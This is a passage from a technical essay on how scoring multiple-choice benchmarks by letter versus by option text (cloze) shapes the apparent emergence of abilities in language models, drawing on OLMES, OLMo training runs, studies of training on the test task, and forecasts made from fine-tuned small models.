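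Wiegreffe and colleagues followed one model through its training. Their test, like the one for Chinchilla, gives the answer in the prompt, which states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. All the models they compared scored 100% when they could write the colour itself. When the answer had to be a letter, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo base model went from almost chance to almost 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Its size did not change, so more training was enough to produce the improvement.

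Accuracy reached its ceiling long before the model became confident. At 100,000 steps, the right letter was usually only slightly ahead of the others, and its lead kept growing with further training.

Models much smaller than the Chinchilla version that failed can now do well in letter format. In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025) compared models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on MMLU, scored by letter. The 1.5-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 got 60%, more than twice the score of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so it had many more chances to learn both the facts and the format.

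The researchers' own model, Gamayun, also has 1.5 billion parameters. An earlier version scored 29.0%. After they added examples of instructions and answers to its pretraining data, it scored 43.9%, with the same number of parameters and about the same amount of training. Some of that gain may come from facts in the added examples. To give the model more practice without teaching it new facts, they later fine-tuned it on a mixture that included about 380,000 multiple-choice questions, all written from documents already in its pretraining data. Its score rose to 46.4%.

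Developers still run into the problem. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice questions correctly but in whole paragraphs, even when the prompt asked for only a letter. It also describes an attempt to fix this by adding artificial questions to the fine-tuning data. Each question quotes one of the listed options and asks for its label, which is almost the same task Lieberum and colleagues used to test Chinchilla.

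Size may still matter, because a larger model may need fewer examples to pick up a rare skill. That would explain why the largest Chinchilla learned to name the letter from ordinary training data, and why extra training helped the large InstructGPT so much more than the small one. But DeepMind trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla by a rule that gives larger models more text. If the smaller versions followed the same rule, they also saw fewer multiple-choice questions, and the jump in the letter score reflects more training as well as size.

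## OLMo during training: two ways of asking the same questions

Testing one model repeatedly while it trains keeps size constant, unlike comparing Chinchilla's three sizes. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, reports such tests of OLMo-7B-0424, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The model was tested on the same questions in letter format and in cloze format, which scores the text of each option.

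### One question in two formats

One of their examples, slightly shortened, looks like this:

| | Letter format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core? A. basalt B. iron C. magma D. quartz Answer: | Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core? Answer: |
| Continuations compared | A, B, C, D | basalt, iron, magma, quartz |
| Correct continuation | B | iron |

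In cloze format, the evaluator adds one option at a time to the prompt and records the probability that the model gives it. The prompt doesn't include the other options, and the model doesn't need symbol binding. This is closer to what a base model does in training, but it doesn't suit every question. The original wording of this question includes "which of the following materials", but no list follows in cloze format. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the other options.

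In both formats, five solved examples come before the question. Gu and colleagues chose the examples by hand so that the correct answers were spread fairly evenly across the letters. They also put a space before each letter in the list so that each one is the same token as the matching letter after "Answer:".

### Adjusting for how an answer is worded

The probability of an answer's text after the question, P(answer | question), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. If the model gives each token of a six-token answer a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of 1.6%, lower than a one-token answer with a probability of 10%. Researchers have tried several adjustments to correct for this, known as normalisation.

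| Normalisation | Score of an answer | Why researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | ln P(answer \| question) | It is simple, and enough when the options are single words such as "yes" and "no" |
| Per token | ln P(answer \| question) / number of tokens | Long answers no longer lose just for being long |
| Per character | ln P(answer \| question) / number of characters | It also corrects for length, but does not depend on how a tokenizer splits the text |
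| Against the probability without the question | ln [P(answer \| question) / P(answer \| "Answer:")] | Answers with unusual wording no longer lose just for being unusual |

Per token, the six-token answer scores −0.69 and the one-token answer scores −2.3, so the model picks the six-token answer. The last method helps with an option like "whirlpool bath", which is a less likely phrase than "bathtub" regardless of the question. If the question makes "whirlpool bath" 50 times more probable and "bathtub" only 5 times more probable, the model picks "whirlpool bath".

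Gu and colleagues doubted the usual argument for counting characters, since the scores only have to rank options within one model, which has one tokenizer. Counting characters also gives "yes" an advantage over "no" because "yes" is one letter longer. They still used this method for MMLU and several other tests because it generally gave the best or nearly the best scores on them.

The choice of normalisation can determine whether a model seems to have an ability. On OpenBookQA, where guessing scores 25%, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia scored 20% without normalisation, 29% with normalisation per character, 30% per token, and 40% when each answer's probability was measured relative to its probability without the question. On MMLU, however, the four methods differed by less than 4 points for each of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues compared, so the choice matters little for the OLMo results.

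### A jump in one format only

On MMLU's validation questions, OLMo's cloze score was above chance from early in training. Its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, then rose past the cloze score, which levelled off.

The number of parameters, the questions and the all-or-nothing scoring rule were the same for both formats, so none of these can explain why only one curve jumped. A researcher who had only the letter scores would conclude that the model's knowledge emerged at 400 billion tokens, although the model could already pick out some of the right answers before then.

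The timing fits the test by Wiegreffe and colleagues that required no knowledge. In that test, an Olmo model of the same size learned to give the right letter between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. That is roughly 340 to 420 billion tokens, assuming about 4 million tokens per step, the figure *Olmo 3* (2025) gives for a later model of this size. The earlier model's steps may have been a different size, but the agreement suggests that both tests detected the same change.

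But learning the format may not account for the whole rise. On MMLU's test questions, the finished model scored 54.4% by letter and 42.4% by cloze. The earlier correction for guessing lowers these scores to 39% and 23%. The graph can't show how the model would have scored by letter at 300 billion tokens if it had already learned the format.

The same uncertainty affects a well-publicised gain of 24 points on MMLU. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024) reported this gain over the previous version in April 2024, when it announced this model under its other name. Ai2 credited better data, a new two-stage training procedure and changes to the model's design. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the letter score rose from 28.3% to 54.4% between the two versions, but the cloze score rose only from 40.5% to 42.4%. A ceiling on cloze scores does not explain the small gain, since Llama 3 8B reached 51%. Most of the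 24-point gain seems to reflect the new version's ability to handle the letter format.

The new version had probably practised the letter format. According to VentureBeat, its second training stage used all the available data from Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. The model's scores on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, also suggest this. It scored 85.8% by letter, above the 83.2% of Llama 3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters, but 70.4% by cloze, below Llama 3 70B's 75.8%. Its training data may well have contained similar questions in letter format. However, the second stage cannot have started the rise on MMLU, because it covered only the last 50 billion tokens.

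### Fifteen models on one science test

Gu and colleagues also compared 15 finished base models in both formats. These are some of the results on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Letter | Cloze | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 24.1% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| OLMo 7B (first version) | 27.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Falcon 7B | 27.2% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
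| StableLM 2 1.6B | 50.6% | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 56.2% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3% | 57.1% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7% | 69.0% | 93.7% |

Eight of the nine weakest models scored between 24% and 28% by letter, close to chance, but between 31% and 50% by cloze. The exception was StableLM 2, which could use the letters despite having only 1.6 billion parameters. Falcon has more than four times as many parameters and did slightly better by cloze, but scored near chance by letter.

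No model scored between 28.1% and 50.6% by letter, so a graph of those scores would appear to show a sudden transition. The cloze scores had no comparable gap, and the models on either side of the letter-score gap had similar cloze scores.

For strong models, cloze has the opposite fault. Llama 3 70B got 6% of the questions wrong when scored by letter and 31% wrong when scored by cloze. A model probably couldn't pick the right letter so often without knowing most of the answers, so cloze must miss much of what it knows, as text scores did for InstructGPT.

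Published scores often don't show which format was used. Meta reported 78.6% for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge with 25 solved examples, while Hugging Face's public leaderboard gave 60.2% for what was described as the same test. Meta had used letters, and Hugging Face had used cloze. Llama 3 8B's lead over Llama 2 13B was less than a point on the leaderboard but 11 points when the models were scored by letter.

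### What the listed options give away

The letter format can also overstate what a model knows, because the model can rule out wrong options without being able to produce the right answer. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this effect in 27 models on 15 tests. The models wrote out their reasoning, either after seeing the options or without them. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options.

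Lucky guesses account for some of this gain. To allow for them, Raman and colleagues defined exploitation on questions with k options as

E = (score with options − 1/k) − score without options × (k − 1)/k

For example, a model that scores 50% without options would reach 62.5% by guessing among four options whenever it did not know the answer. If it scores 85% with options, E is 22.5 points. Nearly all the models did better with options than guessing could explain.

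A model might also work out a wrong answer and then choose the closest option. This explained about 23% of the questions that a reasoning model got right only with the options. Some options reveal the answer by themselves. When Raman and colleagues hid the questions and showed only the options, all but one of the reasoning models still scored above 80% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question. For example, one PIQA question asks how to remove rust from a bath, and the options are to clean it with grapefruit and salt or with grapefruit and pepper. A reader can guess the answer without seeing the question. Models may also remember some of the questions from training.

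In another test, Raman and colleagues sometimes replaced the correct option with a statement that no other option was correct. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose this statement only 58% of the time when it was the right answer. In the other cases, it chose a wrong option or gave no usable answer.

The 30-to-40-point gap is probably too large for the models in OLMES, which name a letter immediately and so cannot eliminate options in writing. Raman and colleagues also used a program to match free answers to a reference, and it may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. Llama 3 70B could probably answer between 69.0% and 93.7% of ARC-Challenge questions without help, but neither figure is a strict limit.

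### A bend in the curve

OLMES requires evaluators to run each test in both formats and report the model's better score. This gives weak models credit for knowledge they cannot express by choosing a letter, while strong models keep their higher letter-format scores. It also reduces the effect of a model always preferring the same letter, because such a model scores near chance when answering by letter and its cloze score is reported instead.

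Reporting the higher of the two scores can put a bend in the curve but cannot make it jump, because the higher of two continuous curves is itself continuous. The reported score follows the cloze score until the curves cross, and the letter score after that. The letter score has to be rising faster at the crossing in order to overtake, so the reported curve always bends upwards there, which makes it look as if an ability has begun to emerge.

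In the table above, the better of the two scores rises by 39.5 points from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 70B. The cloze score rises by 14.8 points, and the other 24.7 come from switching to the letter score. Taking the better score joins the slow part of the cloze curve to the fast part of the letter curve. It doesn't create the improvement, since the letter score alone rises by 41.1 points.

The bend matters most for forecasts. Someone who extended the trend in OLMo's better MMLU score up to 400 billion tokens would have been predicting the cloze score, which ended at 42.4%, 12 percentage points below the reported score of 54.4%.

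An average over many tests hides the bend, because models switch formats at different points on different tests. Of the ten tests in OLMES, Llama 2 7B scored higher when answering by letter on one, Llama 2 13B on four and Llama 3 70B on eight. Taking the higher of two noisy scores also inflates the result slightly. On OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, the inflation would be about 1.2 points if the two formats were equally good and their errors independent. Plotting the two scores separately avoids these problems, and Gu and colleagues published both for all 15 models.

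### What developers do now

Some developers rely on cloze during training. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter Arabic model whose cloze score on an Arabic version of MMLU improved steadily. The model's developers considered cloze the more reliable measure of progress. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2 used OLMES for its next generation of models.

By Olmo 3, in late 2025, Ai2 had replaced the better-score rule with one fixed format per test. It scores MMLU, ARC, PIQA and CommonsenseQA by letter. It scores HellaSwag and WinoGrande by cloze, because their questions ask for a continuation or a missing word. A fixed format prevents the bend, since no model switches formats. But it leaves small models at chance on the letter tests, and Ai2 needs small models to decide what data to train on. The largest models in these data experiments had 1 billion parameters and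 were trained on 100 billion tokens, a quarter of what OLMo-7B-0424 had seen when its letter score began to rise.

For these experiments, Ai2 made an easier set of tests that measures only how much probability a model gives to the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(answer | question) / number of bytes in the answer

"Iron" is four bytes long, so a probability of 1/16 gives 1 bit per byte and a probability of 1/4 gives 0.5. Lower is better. According to *Olmo 3*, bits per byte shows differences between models with as few as 190 million parameters, and its rankings of models correlate with those on the main tests. But it can improve when a model learns only the form of an answer, as the loss on BIG-Bench answers can.

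Ai2 also compared how different tests rank models, using about 23,000 scores from 70 models. Tests with written answers and cloze tests ranked models similarly, but letter tests ranked them differently. The format therefore affects which model ranks highest, even among models that have learned to answer with letters.

### Do some tests suit one format?

Ai2's choice of cloze for HellaSwag and WinoGrande agrees with the average results in *Models Know Models Best*, in which Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. Without solved examples, the models scored 24 to 36 points higher with letter answers than with cloze on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They scored 8 to 36 points higher with cloze on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. Lee and colleagues conclude that letters suit questions that require comparing the options, while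 cloze suits those that ask for a natural continuation.

Their detailed results suggest that this preference is less stable than the averages imply. On HellaSwag, a few solved examples had very different effects on different base models:

| Model | Letter, no example | Letter, one example | Letter, ten examples | Cloze, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25% | 25% | 26% | 63% |
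| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 51% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 84% | 85% | 77% |
| Qwen3 14B | 36% | 90% | 89% | 80% |

A single example raised Qwen3 8B's letter score on HellaSwag from near chance to above its cloze score, so the test does not always favour cloze. Gu and colleagues had wondered whether letter scores would overtake cloze scores as models improved. In their extended results, letter scores were higher for several models, including Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 97.5% by letter.

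Models have to learn the cloze format too. On CommonsenseQA, one example raised Qwen3 8B's cloze score from 31% to 71%. Lee and colleagues' cloze prompts ended with the question, so without an example the model had little sign that a short answer should come next. They also normalised scores per token on every test, which Gu and colleagues had found worked poorly for OpenBookQA. Both decisions probably made answering by letter look better by comparison.

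Lee and colleagues chose the format for each question separately. They trained a small classifier on the tested model's results on other questions to predict which format would work better. On average, this scored 5.7 points higher than the model's better single format on HellaSwag, 7.0 higher on WinoGrande and 7.4 higher on PIQA, but 1.2 lower on MMLU. When they instead trained the classifier on people's judgements about the questions' wording, scores fell on almost every test, including by 17 points on OpenBookQA.

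These gains may not be real, because Lee and colleagues list the position of the correct answer among the classifier's inputs. Llama 3.2 1B scored 49% by letter on PIQA, about what it would get by always answering A. A classifier given the correct answer's position could choose the letter format whenever the answer was A and cloze otherwise. With a cloze score of 77%, that would give about 88%, close to the reported 88.4%. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives about 72%, close to the reported 71.8%. If the classifier was given the correct positions during testing, its gains are not evidence that individual questions suit one format better than the other.

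## Fifty-six base models given the same practice before the test

How early a model learns the letter format depends partly on how many exam-style questions are in its training data, so two models with equal knowledge can get very different MMLU scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tried to remove this difference in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They tested 56 base models, gave them all the same extra practice, and tested them again.

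Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the problem "training on the test task", which means preparing a model for the kind of work that a test requires. This is different from training on the test questions themselves, which would be cheating or an accident. The developers of Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 1.7, for example, included instructions with answers in the pretraining data. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training text partly by its effect on benchmark scores, which can favour exam-like text without anyone intending it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard these practices as legitimate and in any case impossible to police. They compare them to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers did not forbid.

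### Newer models and older ones

The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and the most recent dated from June 2024. The researchers estimated training compute as 6 FLOPs per parameter per training token, so Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, used about 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs. They then split the models at November 2023, since developers' reports began to mention exam-like pretraining data at around that time, and fitted this formula to the scores:

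score = chance + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

C is training compute and c is the logarithm of the point of emergence. Below that point the middle term is zero, and above it the score rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. For example, if MMLU scores start to rise from 25% at 10²² FLOPs and gain 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute, an older model trained with 10²³ FLOPs should score 45%. If θ is 7 points, a newer model with the same compute should score 52%.

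The actual lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. A reader of the leaderboards would have concluded that developers had learned to get much better results from the same compute.

The researchers then gave every model the same practice. For MMLU, they fine-tuned the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other tests. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Each model trained on each dataset three times. Older models improved far more than newer ones, often starting at chance and gaining more than 10 points. The gap between the two groups shrank to about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. On MMLU, the newer models were now very slightly behind.

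Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and the two groups' scores could have converged because it damaged the newer models more. The standard learning rate did lower the scores of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, so the researchers used a smaller one for them. As a check, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models as they were. On MMLU, this moved the newer models from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead.

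The researchers also produced a similar lead using only older models. They fine-tuned one copy of each of the larger ones and compared these copies with the originals. The tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. After both groups got the full practice, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Moving the split from November 2023 to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results, and so did dividing the models by language. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and about 12 on GSM8K, but this lead also nearly vanished once all the models had the same practice. The November 2023 split therefore roughly reflects how much practice a model had already had.

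### The same questions by letter and by cloze

The results so far could mean that the newer models knew more and that the practice questions taught the older models the facts they lacked. Changing the question format tests this explanation better than fine-tuning does. The leaderboard the researchers followed scores ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by cloze, so they tested all 56 models that way and then again with the answer options listed and lettered. They also scored MMLU by cloze.

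| Test and format | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letter | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge, letter | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, letter | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 points | not given |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 0.1 points | not given |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 points | not given |

Newer models had a large lead on all three tests when they had to name a letter, but no significant lead on any of them when they did not. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain this pattern, because a model that had memorised the answers to ARC should also assign a higher probability to the text of those answers.

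Cloze scores may be less sensitive than letter scores. In the OLMES comparison, the ARC-Challenge gain from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 70B was only about a third as large by cloze as by letter. Even so, if the newer models' 12-point lead on ARC came from knowledge, their cloze lead should have been roughly 4 points, but it was 0.1. This rough check supports the researchers' conclusion that newer models were mainly better at multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

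Wu and Lo propose a different explanation for flat scores. In their account, models get worse and then better on hard questions as they grow, and better, then worse, then better again on easy ones. The opposite trends at first cancel out, which keeps the total flat. That may happen on some tests, but on ARC and HellaSwag, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a flat stretch followed by a rise only when the models had to answer by letter, even though the answers are equally hard to know in either format.

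### The point of emergence moves

The researchers then used the same method to study emergence. They tested only the older models, which had had less practice, at several stages of the fine-tuning and estimated the point of emergence at each stage. They also fitted a straight line to score against the logarithm of compute and calculated its R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for.

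| Practice examples | MMLU, point of emergence (FLOPs) | MMLU, R² of straight line | GSM8K, point of emergence (FLOPs) | GSM8K, R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 | – | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| 320,000 | – | – | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

With 64,000 practice examples, the compute at which emergence appeared on MMLU fell by a factor of 23, from about that of Pythia 6.9B to about that of Pythia 410M. The test still scored answers as right or wrong, so a change of metric did not cause this shift. Changing the metric alone does not remove the jump on MMLU, which remains under the Brier score.

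The starting value is surprisingly close to the point where OLMo's letter score began to rise, which was about 400 billion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs for a 7-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues had put the threshold for MMLU much higher, at roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Their estimate was for other models, and the gaps between the model sizes they had limited its precision.

The table shows that practice moves the point of emergence to lower compute, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that emergence gradually disappears. Tuned models below that point still do no better than chance on MMLU. By the researchers' formula for compute, about seven of the older models fall below the original point, but only the two smallest Pythias fall below the final one. This shift also explains much of the improvement in R², because a straight line fits better when fewer models are on the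 flat part of the curve. The two trends in the table are therefore largely the same finding.

Still, the change matters for forecasting. Before the practice, all eight Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU, so someone with only those models had no trend to extend and might have wondered whether larger ones would do any better. After it, the Pythia models lay on about the same line as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, whose largest versions used up to 39 times as much compute as the largest Pythia.

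Practice removed the flat stretch and the differences between families, but models with more compute still scored higher. Much of the rise in MMLU scores with scale therefore has some cause other than format, and growing knowledge is the obvious candidate. Chinchilla's text scores support the same conclusion.

### Did the practice teach the form or the subject?

Fine-tuning changes a model, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that the ability was there before. For MMLU, the size and source of the practice set suggest that the models mostly learned the answer format. The practice questions contained about 30 million tokens, so three passes through them equal only 0.03% of Pythia's training text. They also came from other tests, so they are unlikely to have taught the models much about all 57 of MMLU's subjects.

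Results on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, show how specific the practice was to the four-option format. The fine-tuned models had practised mostly with four options, so they had seldom had to answer with a letter after D. Newer models led by 3.6 points on MMLU Pro before the practice and by 2.4 afterwards. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, the lead was 4.9 points before practice and 1.6 after, which was no longer significant. Facts learned during practice should have helped about equally with both versions, whereas familiarity with four letters should help more with the shorter list, where the lead did shrink more.

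Scoring the tuned models by cloze too would have been a more direct check, but the study does not include this comparison. If the practice had taught facts, cloze scores should have risen along with letter scores. The comparison would also have shown how much of its tuned score each small model could already have reached by cloze before tuning. Some of the 100,000 questions surely taught the models something, so I would expect a small rise in cloze scores.

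GSM8K is weaker evidence about format. The model has to work out and write an answer, and there is no cloze version to show what it could do without the required form. Each prompt already contained five solved problems, which should have made the form fairly clear. The practice consisted of 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions, which could also have taught the models mathematics. Training on 64,000 examples lowered the point of emergence 23-fold on MMLU but only about fivefold on GSM8K, as one would expect if the models had more to learn than how to present an answer.

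The GSM8K results therefore support a narrower conclusion, that the newer models' 19-point lead came mostly from the kind of data they were trained on, since older models reached the same scores after training on the same data. The lead would have vanished whether that data taught a format or a skill. The true difference after practice could also be larger than the measured half a point. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated how much newer models gained from anything other than practice. The estimate for GSM8K was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a true difference of 6 points in either direction would not be surprising. For MMLU the standard error was only 0.9.

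That analysis assumes that further practice eventually stops helping. Newer models had already had some practice, so they still have more in total after every model gets the same additional amount, and this would give them an advantage if more practice kept helping. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat the fact that older models caught up as some evidence for the assumption. This is reasonable but slightly circular, because the catching up is also what they want to explain.

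On other tests, the practice did not always eliminate the newer models' lead. The lead disappeared on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MuSR, a reasoning test. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, it fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 points and remained statistically significant. The researchers suspect that notation is the reason, since these problems contain many more typeset formulas than the practice data did. But the result would look the same if practice on grade-school problems had taught the models grade-school mathematics and little else.

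### A reported ceiling in OPT and Pythia

The Pythia results are also relevant to the claim in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) that Pythia and OPT, an older family from Meta, have a ceiling on tasks that require knowledge. Marín tested both families at sizes from 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed between about 19% and 20% at every size, while the loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concludes that developers gain little on tasks that require knowledge by going beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters. He did the experiments in January 2024 and leaves open whether the architecture is the cause.

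How the models had to answer is crucial here, but the paper does not report the prompt, the number of solved examples or the rule for turning the output into a choice. If the models had to name a letter, one would expect flat scores from Pythia regardless of what it had learned.

Guessing at random would give about 25%, and Marín interprets the lower figure as a learned bias towards wrong answers. A simpler possibility is that some models always answered A. If A was correct for about 50 of the 250 questions, each of those models would score about 20%, regardless of size. Khatun and Brown found that many small models behave this way, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also mention a strong preference for A among smaller models. Counting how often each model chose each letter would show whether that happened here.

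The paper's formula for the loss measures the probability of the correct answer, so the falling loss means that the correct answer became more probable. The paper describes the fall as growing confidence in wrong answers, but the loss does not show that. If the correct answer was a letter, losses of 3.1 and 2.1 correspond to typical probabilities of about 4.5% and 12%. An even split among the four letters would give a lower loss, 1.39, so the larger models may have been learning that a letter should come next, without yet learning which one. If the loss was calculated on something else, such as the text of the answer, it provides little information about how well the models chose a letter.

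In another experiment in the same paper, Marín copied attention patterns between two OPT models. Their listed MMLU scores before the change, 50% and 43.8%, are hard to reconcile with a ceiling at 20%. The scores in this experiment are all multiples of one sixteenth, so it probably used only 16 questions, possibly from other MMLU subjects. The reported "complete collapse" of the larger model would then be a fall from seven correct answers to none.

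These results don't prove that OPT and Pythia learned more mathematics than their scores showed. The study of 56 models did not include OPT and reported only overall MMLU scores, and Pythia could be close to chance on university algebra even after practice. But a general limit on what this kind of network can learn is implausible, because Qwen2.5, which also predicts text one token at a time, scored 60% on MMLU with 1.5 billion parameters. To test the claim for OPT and Pythia, one could score the same 250 questions by cloze, or fine-tune the models on multiple-choice questions from other subjects before retesting them.

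### Forecasting from fine-tuned small models

If practice moves the point of emergence to smaller models in a regular way, a developer might be able to use that shift to predict where an ability would emerge without practice. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, using only models that still scored at or near chance. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, by contrast, had needed smaller models that sometimes succeeded.

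The experiments used versions of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. They measured progress by the loss on pretraining text rather than by compute. Models of different sizes with the same loss had similar scores, both before and after fine-tuning, so many saved versions of one small model could stand in for a series of larger ones.

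The score stays at its floor until the loss falls to some value E, and then rises. Fine-tuning on more examples raises E, which means that a weaker model can already do better than chance. Snell and colleagues described the relationship with the formula

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. To predict the ordinary point of emergence, they set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt. In an invented case with α = 1, suppose scores start to rise at a loss of 2.10 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and at 2.00 after 500. Each tenfold reduction in examples lowers E by 0.10, so with five examples in the prompt, the rise should start at 1.80.

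They fitted the formula to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the larger models to check the result. On all four tests, the predicted value of E was within 0.1 of the true value, which met their criterion for success. They then left out the later versions of the small model to see how early they could make a prediction.

| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
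|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A small error in the loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In another test, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that even the 70-billion-parameter version almost never solved without tuning. They predicted that the ability would emerge at a loss 0.15 lower than that version's, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the loss is nearly a threefold difference in size. The loss of smaller models falls faster as they grow, so the error for OpenLLaMA should correspond to a smaller difference. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because Meta did not train a Llama 2 of that size.

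The GSM8K result also needs some caution. Three of the small model's versions were technically past the point of emergence, although they scored below 3%, about what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. One forecast from an earlier version also narrowly failed, between two that succeeded.

The forecasts do not depend on whether fine-tuning brings out a skill the model already has or helps it learn the skill sooner. Snell and colleagues say they don't know which it does. For MMLU, they fine-tuned on the benchmark's own test questions and evaluated on a separate set of its questions, so their models could learn more of the subject matter than models trained on questions from other tests. Whether the model already had the skill matters less to a developer worried about a dangerous ability. If a few hundred examples are enough to make a small model succeed, users with access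 to fine-tuning can do the same, and a larger model may soon need no examples.

However, a factor of four gives little warning. OpenAI's forecast covered a thousandfold range, though for an easier problem. The fine-tuning method also assumes that the larger model will have the same architecture and similar training data. If its developers add a few million exam questions to the pretraining data, its point of emergence will move before anyone fine-tunes it.

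### No jump among thousands of leaderboard models

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a re-analysis in which Sun and Wang (2025) looked for jumps in a much larger collection of models. The re-analysis covered two sets of results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, one with 1,186 models on six tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and the other with 4,569 models on six harder tests. The second set includes almost every model on the leaderboard, which had 4,576 when it stopped taking submissions in March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

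Sun and Wang fitted a flexible curve of score against parameter count for each test, allowing for differences between architectures. Scores rose gradually or in waves up to about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones, and became erratic beyond that. None of the twelve curves had a sharp transition. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

Most leaderboard models had already had practice, which may explain why this result differs from the 56-model study, where untuned models did show a flat stretch on MMLU. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, reports that 63% of the models in the first set were fine-tuned, 15% were instruction-tuned and only 13.5% were purely pretrained. If practice moves the point of emergence to much smaller models,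 a collection like this should show a fairly smooth rise.

Sun and colleagues report that the MMLU curve for the pretrained models alone mostly stayed around zero, meaning that size had little measurable effect. Even in the full set, MMLU scores did not start to rise until about 1.3 billion parameters, although they say elsewhere in the paper that none of their curves has a flat stage.

The method would also tend to hide jumps. If ten families each jump from 25% to 65%, but at ten different sizes, their average rises in ten steps of 4 points, and fitting a smooth curve removes even those steps. Number of parameters is also a poor measure of scale for such a mixed group, because a model with 7 billion parameters may have been trained on 300 billion tokens or 15 trillion. The sizes are unevenly spread too, with a fifth of the models in the first set between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters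 and only about 2% above 35 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) warns against treating its own plots of leaderboard scores against model size as a controlled law of how ability grows with parameters.

The leaderboard results therefore compare published models of different sizes, most of which had been tuned by then. They can't show whether any one family improves suddenly as it grows, because testing that requires models that differ only in scale.

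## Mathematics scores after reinforcement learning

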